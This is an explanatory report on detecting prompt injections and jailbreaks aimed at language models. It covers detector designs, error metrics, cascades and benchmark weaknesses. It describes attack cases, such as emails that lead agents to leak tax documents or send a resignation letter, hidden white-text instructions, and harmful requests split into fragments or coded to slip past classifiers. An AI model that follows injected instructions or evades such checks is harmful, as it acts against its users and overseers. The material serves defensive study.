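# Can language models reliably detect malicious intent hidden in other instructions?

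## What does it mean to detect malicious intent in an instruction?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary language, and some people write instructions intended to cause harm. To catch such instructions, developers often add a detector, a second model or classifier that decides whether a text contains an attack but does not carry out the user's task.

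In the plainest case, a user asks an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, search or a browser) to summarise their unread emails. One email, sent by an outsider, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an address the outsider controls. The agent has to read the email to summarise it, and may then follow the instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents this case as a hypothetical, but the company also produced a working attack of the same kind in its own tests. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, and while working on it the agent came across a malicious email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user may also be unable to see the malicious instruction. In an example from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, it is written in white text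 inside what looks like a vendor's inquiry.

Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text that tries to make a language model follow someone other than the people it works for. The injection is indirect when it is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and direct when the attacker types it into the application.

### One stream of text

The agent's mistake comes from how a language model processes text. An application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever the tools have returned so far into one long input. The model splits this input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. No step in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as data.

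*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly built websites would run them. Programmers prevented this with parameterised queries, which send the typed text to the database separately so that the database can never interpret it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

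Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and documents into the model. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its later layers work on. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues point out in *ASIDE* (2025) that a token gets the same embedding in an instruction as in a document, so the model has to infer its role from the surrounding text. They gave tokens in documents a different embedding by rotating each pair of numbers by 90 degrees, and retrained several models to use it. Their main test, on 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text, measured whether a model carried out an unrelated request placed in the instruction but ignored the same request placed in the text. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for models that had only markers and a written explanation to separate the two. On one set of indirect injections,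 the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but on another set the rate fell only from 45% to 36%.

That is an improvement, but still some way from a boundary. It also requires the application to know in advance which text is data, which an email program does but a general chatbot often does not. Ordinary models lack even this separation, and in October 2026 *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) still described current models as passing every token through the same mechanism, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers put markers around outside text, which helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that these markers "do not create a hard security boundary".

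Developers therefore use a separate detector to screen outside text before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) calls this the cheapest defence to deploy because a developer can add a detector without altering the agent or its model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives another reason: the company can update its automated monitors quickly when it discovers a new attack. Anthropic also runs classifiers over all untrusted content that enters the model's input.

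The problem is only a few years old. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 stopped translating a passage because it contained an instruction to do something else. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. In the same post he questioned using more AI to detect injections, since an attacker can target the detecting model too. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), showing that an attacker does not need access to an application if the application retrieves the attacker's text on its own.

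### Two tasks under one name

"Detection" in this field covers two tasks, and the attacker is a different person in each.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. Liu describes a typical setting, in which the attacker controls part of a tool's output (the text it returns to the agent), such as a calendar entry, a product review or a single table cell, but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. The detector reads each tool output before the agent does. If it raises an alarm, the system drops the output or stops the task and asks a human. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US standards institute NIST (2025) adds that the user is often the person harmed.

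Injected text need not mention anything dangerous, so a filter that looks for dangerous subjects can miss a polite request to forward an email. Some injections aim at a consequential act, such as sending money or running code, while others only distract the agent with an unrelated task or spoil the format of the answer the user wanted. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore treats injection as a problem of "instruction-boundary confusion" more than of harmful text.

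When a detector looks for harmful requests, the attacker is the user. A harmful request asks for help with something dangerous or forbidden, and a jailbreak is a way of wording it so that a model answers despite its safeguards. The text is clearly an instruction from the user, so the detector has to judge whether a good answer would do harm. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) distinguishes guardrails that inspect the user's prompt from those that inspect the model's reply before the user receives it. Inspecting the reply can help because a heavily disguised request may still draw an openly dangerous answer. Attackers may also spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation, so that a detector that reads one message at a time gets only fragments of it. The tests in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) therefore include single prompts,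 questions with their answers, and longer conversations.

The literature does not consistently distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and NIST discusses defences against jailbreaks under the heading of direct prompt injection. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of injection attacks, offers a clearer rule. It defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides instructions that an application or a user has given. By this rule, making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though it produces no dangerous content. A role-play trick on a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, since there is no instruction to override. Some attacks are both, but a detector's good score on one task is weak evidence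 about its performance on the other. A product description that promises to "detect malicious prompts" does not specify which task the maker tested.

### Words as evidence of intent

Neither kind of detector observes the writer's intent. Each has only the text and whatever other information its design provides. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies the simplest design, in which the detector receives a single piece of text and returns a verdict, with no memory of earlier inputs and no access to the model's reply. Some detectors also receive a label for the source of the text. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the user's request alongside the tool output and asked them to judge whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. This is closer to a question about intent, because "forward the tax documents" is an ordinary request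 when it comes from the user but an attempted theft when it comes from a stranger.

The people who build the tests cannot observe intent either, so they need a rule for deciding which texts count as malicious. Liu ran the same sequence of tool calls twice, once in a clean environment and once with attacks inserted, and labelled every output that differed as injected. Here "malicious" means that a researcher put an attack there. For harmful requests, according to *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, developers commonly define or construct a set of cases that violate a policy and train a classifier on them, so "malicious" comes to mean "like the violations in the set". Both are reasonable ways to get labels, but a detector learns from them whichever features of wording, format or subject tend to accompany the label, and those features match bad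 intent only as far as the examples were representative. The detector will therefore miss attacks that lack these features and flag harmless texts that have them.

### Counting the errors

Most detectors give each text a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector gives 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts scores between 0 and 1.

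| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless texts flagged (of 100) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 30 | 76% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 10 | 89% | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 1 | 98% | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 85 of the 100 attacks, a detection rate of 85%. Many papers call this rate recall or the true-positive rate. The detector also flags 10 of the 100 harmless texts, a false-positive rate of 10%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 85 out of 95, or 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is low if either of them is low.

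Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 flags nine fewer harmless texts but misses 25 more attacks. Lowering it to 0.3 instead catches ten more attacks but raises twenty more false alarms. The detector is the same in every row, and only the operator's choice of threshold differs.

F1 is highest in the middle row, but 0.5 is not necessarily the right setting. F1 gives missed attacks and false alarms equal weight, which few operators would do. It also depends, through precision, on the share of texts that are attacks. Half of the texts in this test are attacks, but attacks are rare in an agent's ordinary traffic, so the same detector's precision would be much lower there.

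To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every attack scores above every harmless text. Connecting the table's three points and the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.93.

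Despite this high AUROC, an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts would catch 60 attacks in 100 with this detector. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Liu therefore reports the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, arguing that a detector that screens every tool output processes far more harmless outputs than injected ones. This measure is still a little generous because Liu sets the threshold on the same harmless texts used for the evaluation, while a real operator would have to set it beforehand.

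### What "reliably" would have to mean

A reliable detector must have few misses and few false alarms at the same threshold, since it could eliminate either kind of error alone by flagging everything or nothing. How few is a matter of judgement. Shire and Kim set a target of an F1 of at least 0.95, with false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. For an agent, a 10% false-alarm rate on everyday text would be far too high, because one task can involve many tool outputs and a single false alarm may stop it. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per output will produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of tasks with twenty outputs. Even rare misses can matter. Anthropic wrote of its browser agent that even a 1% success rate for attackers "still represents meaningful risk".

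A detector's error rates must also stay low on text unlike its training data. Shire and Kim observe that most published evaluations report a single F1 score on examples held out from the same collection as the training data. A detector can do well on such a test by learning patterns specific to that collection, which doesn't include the messages in an agent's inbox.

The last condition is that detection must still work against adaptive attackers, who watch how the defended system behaves and revise their attacks. A static attack, by contrast, is written in advance and replayed unchanged. Spam filters and virus scanners have long faced attackers who adapt, and there is no reason to expect those who target language models to behave differently. Yet Liu tested detectors only against static attacks, as did Shire and Kim. Both papers say so, and Liu therefore calls the resulting detection rates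 upper bounds. A claim of reliability needs the detection rate after attackers have learned what the detector blocks and rewritten their messages to avoid it.

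## How do the detectors work?

Detectors differ mainly in what they read. Some read only the outside text, while others read that text together with the user's request, the request together with the model's reply, or the model's internal activity. The application's developer or the model's provider can run the detector. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the provider has the harder job because much of its traffic is ordinary chat, where users have no reason to inject instructions against themselves, so nearly every alarm there would be false.

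### Small classifiers

Prompt Guard 2, a free detector from Meta, is typical of the simplest design. It takes a string of text and returns a score and a label of "benign" or "malicious". According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the detector needs no special prompt or configuration. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a chatbot has.

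Both sizes start from DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft language models that analyse text but do not write it. The model passes the tokens' embeddings through a series of layers that update each one using the others. A final layer turns the result into a logit, which can be any real number. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit z into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88.

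To turn such a model into a detector, developers fine-tune it on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. If the detector gives a text the score p, the penalty is −ln p when the text is an attack and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. An attack scored at 0.9 therefore gets a penalty of 0.11, and one scored at 0.1 gets 2.30. For Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a penalty for extreme confidence on harmless training texts, to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar material. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's technical description, attributes most of the improvement over the first version on Meta's private jailbreak test to this change.

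The same document defines "malicious" narrowly for Prompt Guard 2, as any explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because it was "too broad to be useful". The detector is therefore not meant to flag an email that politely asks the assistant to forward some tax documents and doesn't mention any earlier instructions.

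Detectors can also read only a limited amount of text at once. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred English words, and many web pages are far longer. Meta recommends splitting long inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. Liu ran fifteen small detectors according to their makers' documentation and found limits between 512 and 2,048 tokens. For the Prompt Guard models and a detector called Sheltron, Liu split long inputs, as the documentation specifies, and took the highest score among the pieces. For the rest, Liu cut off whatever exceeded the limit, so any injection past that point never reached the detector.

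Splitting a page into segments makes a false alarm on that page more likely, because false alarms accumulate over segments just as they do over tool outputs. If errors are independent, a detector that flags 0.5% of harmless segments will flag about 9.5% of harmless pages that are twenty segments long. Splitting can also cut an injection in two, though overlapping the segments reduces this risk.

A deeper weakness is that detectors tend to learn incidental features of their training examples, even single words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave a detector from the company ProtectAI a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector put most of its attention on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection.

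Li and Liu's own detector, now known as PIGuard, is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. They first trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot contain an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a learned bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens and added these to the training data. This method takes little compute and finds biases about single words, but it would not reveal a bias about format, such as a tendency to flag tables or database records, because a lone token has no format.

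Most of these classifiers label the text as a whole, so the operator has to discard all of it when it is flagged. Some newer designs are meant to keep the harmless part. According to *SpanGuard* (2026), PromptLocate identifies where the injected instructions are in a document, and DataFilter uses the user's query to determine what to remove before the document reaches the model.

### Training on matched pairs

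Li and Liu corrected biases after the detector had learned them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, instead built training data that makes a detector less likely to learn them. If the attacked pages in a collection are mostly forum posts and the harmless ones mostly news, a detector can do well by recognising forums. Chen and colleagues therefore paired each attacked page with a clean copy without the injection. Both versions include menus, buttons and help text, which contain many legitimate instructions.

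They used 29,500 of these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, whose text version is a fine-tuned 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The loss, which training tries to make small, has three parts. If *a* is the logit for the attacked page and *c* the logit for its clean copy, then

loss = ½ [ln(1 + e^(−a)) + ln(1 + e^c)] + 0.75 × ln(1 + e^(0.5 − a + c))

The two terms in square brackets are ordinary cross-entropy, written for logits. One falls as the attacked page's score rises, and the other falls as the clean copy's score drops. The last term, weighted by 0.75, depends only on the difference between the two scores and favours a gap of at least 0.5, the margin. Some invented scores show how the terms behave.

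| Attacked page (*a*) | Clean copy (*c*) | Classification terms | Pair term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.99 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

In the top row, the detector gives the clean copy a higher score than the attacked page, perhaps because the injection displaced some menu text that the detector had learned to associate with attacks. The pair term and the classification terms are both large. In the middle row, the attacked page scores higher by exactly the margin, which nearly halves the pair term. The classification terms hardly change, because the clean copy's logit of 1.5 is still above the threshold of 0 and would cause a false alarm. The two pages are on opposite sides of that threshold only in the bottom row.

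The classification terms are necessary because a deployed detector sees one page at a time, without a clean copy to compare it to. Scores of 5.0 for the malicious page and 4.5 for its clean copy would meet the margin, but the detector would flag both. The pair term directly trains the detector to widen the gap between the two scores, and features the pages share, such as topic, layout or writing style, do little to widen it. Even without this term, training on pairs partly discourages the detector from relying on shared features, because a detector that gives both pages the same score must be wrong about one of them.

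The text detector trains on a crop centred on the injection and the matching part of the clean copy. In use, the location of any injection is unknown, so the detector scores overlapping 512-token windows and uses the highest logit as the page's score. Chen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each format in which an agent might read a page: HTML, Markdown (simplified text), or the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. A second detector processes screenshots. On their test pages, BrowseSafe-Guard had a higher F1 than any of the general models they prompted to do the same job.

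Matched pairs cannot correct errors in the labels. Chen and colleagues collected pages that a deployed classifier or a set of text patterns had picked out, then had three large models each vote twice on whether a page contained an injection. They kept pages with at least four of the six votes. Injections that those models tend to overlook are therefore scarce in both the training and the test data, so good test results cannot show how the detector handles them.

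### General models as judges

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model without training it for the task. The model, called a judge in this role, receives instructions on what counts as an attack, followed by the text to examine.

The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask for a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the operator can read the probabilities of both answers before the model produces either. Liu computed P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), adding together variants such as "Yes" and "yes". If the variants of "Yes" total 0.36 and those of "No" total 0.54, with the remaining 0.10 on other words, the score is 0.36/0.90, or 0.4. The operator can then set a threshold, as with a small classifier.

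Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities. Chen and colleagues asked most of the commercial models they used for a label of 0 or 1 and a short explanation, and told them to prefer "safe" unless there was clear malicious intent. With only a label, the operator has no threshold to adjust and can trade missed attacks against false alarms only by rewording the instructions.

Judges can also take in more context. Liu told two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, about the user's request and gave them the tool's name and up to 6,000 characters of its output. A task-aware judge still answers only the question in its instructions. Liu asked about unrequested actions and tasks, and one judge caught almost none of the injections that merely changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other wordings, so the wording may explain these misses more than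 the model does.

A judge has to read the untrusted text, so hidden instructions can manipulate it just as they can manipulate the agent it protects. Warning the judge to ignore instructions in the document only adds more text to the same input. A judge without tools can do less damage than an agent because it cannot send an email or delete a file, but a manipulated judge can still let the attack through to an agent that has tools. Small classifiers also read hostile text, but they have no instructions to override, so an attacker has to find wording that gets a low score.

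A detector may also refuse to classify its input. In Chen and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. Counting refusals as alarms therefore produces many more false alarms, but ignoring them lets a large share of attacks through unexamined.

Judges have one clear advantage over relying on the agent's own caution, because a model that is explicitly asked to look for an attack often recognizes one it would follow while busy with a task. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same attacked pages in two separate tests, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

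### Signals inside the model

That knowledge might be detectable inside the model as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a very small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. Other detectors use attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Both methods reuse computation that the model already performs, but they require access to the model's internals, which developers who use a model through a company's API normally lack.

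*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five detectors of this kind on two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each prompt contained a user's task and a labelled block of outside content. For each model, the comparison used 2,000 prompts with an injection and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template.

Gupta and Tembey also checked whether each attack worked. The model answered every attacked prompt, and a second language model judged whether the answer visibly carried out the injected instruction. Quoting the instruction, warning about it or refusing it did not count. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma. They then computed two AUROCs for each detector, one for successful attacks and one for failed attacks, both against the same harmless prompts.

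| Detector | What it reads | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Concepts such as "fraud" that activations encode | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the user's task and to outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
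| Role Confusion | How far outside text resembles system instructions internally | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Activations just before the reply begins | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three detectors did the reverse. This was true on both models. On Gemma, J-Lens detected successful attacks little better than chance.

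Attention Tracker had the highest AUROC for successful attacks on both models. It uses a few attention heads, components of the model that each distribute attention separately, chosen because they attend less to the user's instruction when an injection is present. At the last token before the reply, it divides each head's attention to the user's task by its total attention to the task and the outside text. If a head puts 0.12 of its attention on the task and 0.28 on the outside text, the task's share is 0.3 and the attack score is 0.7. The detector averages this score over the chosen heads, 19 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. It may detect successful attacks well because a model has to draw on the injected text to obey it, which makes the score closely related to whether the model is about to obey.

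PIShield, by contrast, learns to separate clean prompts from injected ones, regardless of how the model responds. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong internal signal of an attack but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one produces a weaker signal but influences the model more. So some internal signals indicate that an injection is present, while others are more closely associated with whether it influences the model. They cite a similar result from Qin and colleagues, whose detector separated attacked from clean prompts perfectly but reached an AUROC of only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would work. A probe trained directly to predict attack success reached 0.953.

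The exposure probe does not fit this explanation well. Its training labels, much like PIShield's, recorded whether the latest tool output contained an injection, yet the probe did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey point to its position just before the reply, but PIShield also reads the end of the prompt. The probe was trained in a different setting, on full agent tasks with tool calls, which may have affected what it learned.

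The choice of attacks may also confound the results. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, which make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. A detector might respond to the added wording rather than to the model's reaction. On Qwen, however, strengthened versions account for only 53 of the 800 successes, and Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large. The added wording therefore cannot explain most of that gap, though other differences in length or style might. The tests also covered only two fairly small models and a single prompt format, so the results may not hold for larger models.

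Even so, the split affects how detectors compare. With all attacks pooled, PIShield has a much higher AUROC on Gemma than Attention Tracker (0.935 against 0.707), but Attention Tracker is ahead on the attacks that actually changed Gemma's behaviour. An operator who wants to know that someone is attempting an attack has reason to prefer a detector that signals the attack's presence, while one who wants to stop a compromised agent needs a detector that signals the attack's influence on the model. J-Lens is further limited for stopping a compromised agent because in this study it also used the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it could not block a reply before it began.

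### Reading request and reply together

Detecting harmful requests requires different context, because the danger lies in what the model gives the user. Anthropic's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons misuse had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two gaps. A user could split a request into harmless-looking fragments that the prompt classifier did not connect, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to the reply classifier, which did not see the prompt.

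An exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the request, replaced the two classifiers. It scores the prompt, then rescores the exchange with each new batch of tokens the model generates, and can stop the reply partway through. Fragments often become recognisable once the model starts assembling them, and a coded word is easier to interpret beside the text that defined it. In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per thousand attempts as the older pair.

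The classifier has to run throughout the reply. This requires a better model, which made the system about 50% more expensive than the older one. A monitor that waits for the full reply can still stop a harmful answer before the user reads it, but it may be too late for an agent, because an injected instruction can lead to a tool call in the agent's first step.

### Cost and cascades

A detector that screens everything an agent reads runs very often, so cost can decide which design is practical. Chen and colleagues estimate that BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor. The frontier models they prompted as judges cost $18.95 to $180.61 per 1,000 pages at list prices, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much. For a task that involves reading twenty pages, the small detector costs less than half a cent and a judge costs $0.38 to $3.61. The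 comparison somewhat favours the small detector, because list prices include the seller's margin and a rented processor costs money even when idle, but these effects are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Small detectors are also fast. BrowseSafe-Guard takes between 81 and 213 milliseconds per page, depending on the form of the page, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 takes 19 milliseconds for a full 512-token segment, according to hipocap's copy of the model card. Probes need even less computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Attention Tracker also uses a model's internal signals, but it is slower in practice because it needs the full table of attention weights, which the fastest software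 for running models does not return.

Operators can combine detectors in a cascade, where a cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one for the final decision. An alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. A hypothetical operator who screened every page with BrowseSafe-Guard and sent 10% of them to the cheapest of the frontier judges would pay about $2.08 per 1,000 pages, instead of $18.95 for sending every page to that judge.

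In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade at Anthropic, most of the cost came from the cheap first-stage classifier, because it had to run on every exchange. It cost about a third as much to run as the expensive second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of exchanges. For every dollar it would have cost to run the second classifier on all traffic, the first stage therefore cost 33 cents and the second 10 cents, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Together with a more efficient second-stage model, this design cost less than a fifth as much as the single exchange classifier.

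To reduce the compute needed for screening, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the screen with a probe on the protected model's activations. The probe has to produce a score while the reply is still in progress, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them goes on to give dangerous detail. Ordinary cross-entropy at every token would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. They averaged the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm, and gave most of the weight in the loss to the positions with the highest harm scores. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without a large penalty.

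The final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. For those exchanges, it adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the second classifier's. For example, if the probe's logit is 2.0 and the classifier's is −3.0, the result is −0.25, and the exchange passes if the threshold is 0. Cunningham and colleagues keep the probe's score in the calculation because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do. The whole system uses about one fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier.

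A cascade cannot catch an attack that its first stage fails to escalate. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and improving the second stage cannot raise the total above 95%. For harmful requests, the first stage can be a crude filter for subject matter. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a fast classifier that checks whether content relates to biology. Such a filter doesn't work for injections, because they can appear on a page about anything.

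## How many attacks do they catch, and do the scores carry over?

Published detection rates for static injections range from nearly zero to 100%, and a single detector can score near both extremes. PIGuard, the classifier that Li and Liu trained to ignore suspicious words, caught 95.1% of the injections in one test by Liu and 2.1% in another, with the same limit on false alarms. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the attacks came from and what the detector was trained on.

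### Injections from live websites

Most test collections consist of attacks that researchers wrote, which may not resemble what agents meet on the web. Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, come from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The collection has 38,675 pairs, each made up of an attacked page and its clean copy. These injections appear in 32,187 pairs, and the other 6,488 reuse injections from an earlier collection, BrowseSafe.

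The original pages contained names, messages and other people's writing, so they could not go into a public collection unchanged. Chen and colleagues had a language model replace the names and rewrite the prose around each injection, but kept the injection's original wording. They then made two versions of each rewritten page, an attacked one with the injection and a clean one without it.

Chen and colleagues set aside 9,175 pairs for testing and asked fifteen general-purpose models and one dedicated classifier, Jev 1.13, to classify every page without telling them what the user wanted. The table shows three of the general-purpose models and BrowseSafe-Guard, the small detector that the team trained on the other 29,500 pairs. All figures are for HTML pages.

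| Detector | Accuracy | False-positive rate | F1 | Detection rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.983 | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.1% | 14.3% | 0.916 | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 21.0% | 0.893 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.0% | 4.0% | 0.865 | 80% |

The last column follows from the first two. Half of the test pages are attacked and half are clean, so accuracy is the plain average of the share of attacked pages flagged (the detection rate, *D*) and the share of clean pages passed (one minus the false-positive rate, *F*):

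accuracy = ½ [D + (1 − F)], and therefore D = 2 × accuracy − 1 + F

For GPT-6 Astra this gives 2 × 0.911 − 1 + 0.143 = 0.965, or about 97%. For Claude Opus 5.5 it gives 2 × 0.880 − 1 + 0.040 = 0.80. The Opus figure is approximate because the model gave no valid answer for about 5% of pages, mainly due to refusals, and the pages it did answer may not be evenly split. Including its F1 score in the calculation, which allows for an uneven split, changes the result by less than a percentage point.

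GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same accuracy but tend to make opposite mistakes. Out of 100 attacked and 100 clean pages, GPT-5.5 would miss about two attacks and flag 21 clean pages, while Opus 5.5 would miss 20 attacks and flag four clean pages. Much of this difference may come from how readily each model flags a page. Both models gave only a yes-or-no label, with no threshold to adjust, so they can't be compared at the same false-positive rate. Some older and smaller models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, caught about 11% of the attacks.

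BrowseSafe-Guard has the best scores, and they stay high when the operator allows few false alarms. With a higher threshold, it flagged 0.83% of clean HTML pages, and its F1 of 0.982 at that setting implies a detection rate of about 97% (between 83% and 84% when the same pages came in the other two text formats). But its training pages were collected and rewritten in the same way as the test pages, whereas the general models got only a written description of what to look for. The rewriting may also have left a clue unrelated to the attacks. On most attacked pages, the injection is almost the only long passage that no language model reworded. A detector trained on thousands of such pages could learn to notice the difference in style, which a prompted model has no opportunity to do.

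The test is also easier than deployment because attacks change over time. Chen and colleagues recorded when each production injection appeared and counted the distinct combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal. They found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 133 more in the first nine months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, injections that try to give the model a new role rose from 21% to 35% of the total. A developer could use the dates to train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones, which would be closer to what an operator faces when installing a detector today.

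### The attacks that never enter a test

A larger problem with attacks "from the wild" is that they have to be found first. BrowseSafe++ used the browser agent's own injection classifier and 25 text patterns to find 1,092,957 distinct candidate pages. Only 58,036 received the required four of six votes from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The test could include only attacks that the classifier or the patterns picked up. The vote then removed more of them. Each of the three models had only two votes, so a page needed votes from at least two models, and an injection that only one could recognise was dropped even if that model voted for it both times. The test therefore contains the attacks that existing detectors find, and its detection rates measure how often one detector agrees with several others. GPT-5.5 was both a voter and one of the models tested, so its 98% partly reflects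 agreement with its own votes.

Nobody knows how many attacks the collection process missed, but they could make published detection rates too high. Suppose the process finds 60% of the injections on the web, and a detector catches 97% of those but only 30% of the rest. Its true detection rate would be 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 70%, but the published figure would still be 97%.

The wording of the collected attacks is consistent with a filter of this kind. Chen and colleagues label 37,095 of the 38,675 injections (96%) as explicit and the other 1,580 as indirect or stealthy. Attackers may write explicit commands most of the time, since these are the obvious thing to try and take little effort. Quieter injections may also have been on the pages and gone unnoticed. The collection alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

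Two independent surveys of the web run into the same difficulty. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the Common Crawl archive, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They judged machine-learning detectors too expensive at that scale, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections. They found 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 as instructions aimed at an AI system. Of the confirmed cases, 95% come from 54 templates, and 99% try to override the model's task outright. The 99% figure is unsurprising, because so many of the search phrases were about overriding a task. The 95% figure is more informative, because even a search with thousands of variants found mostly copies of a few originals.

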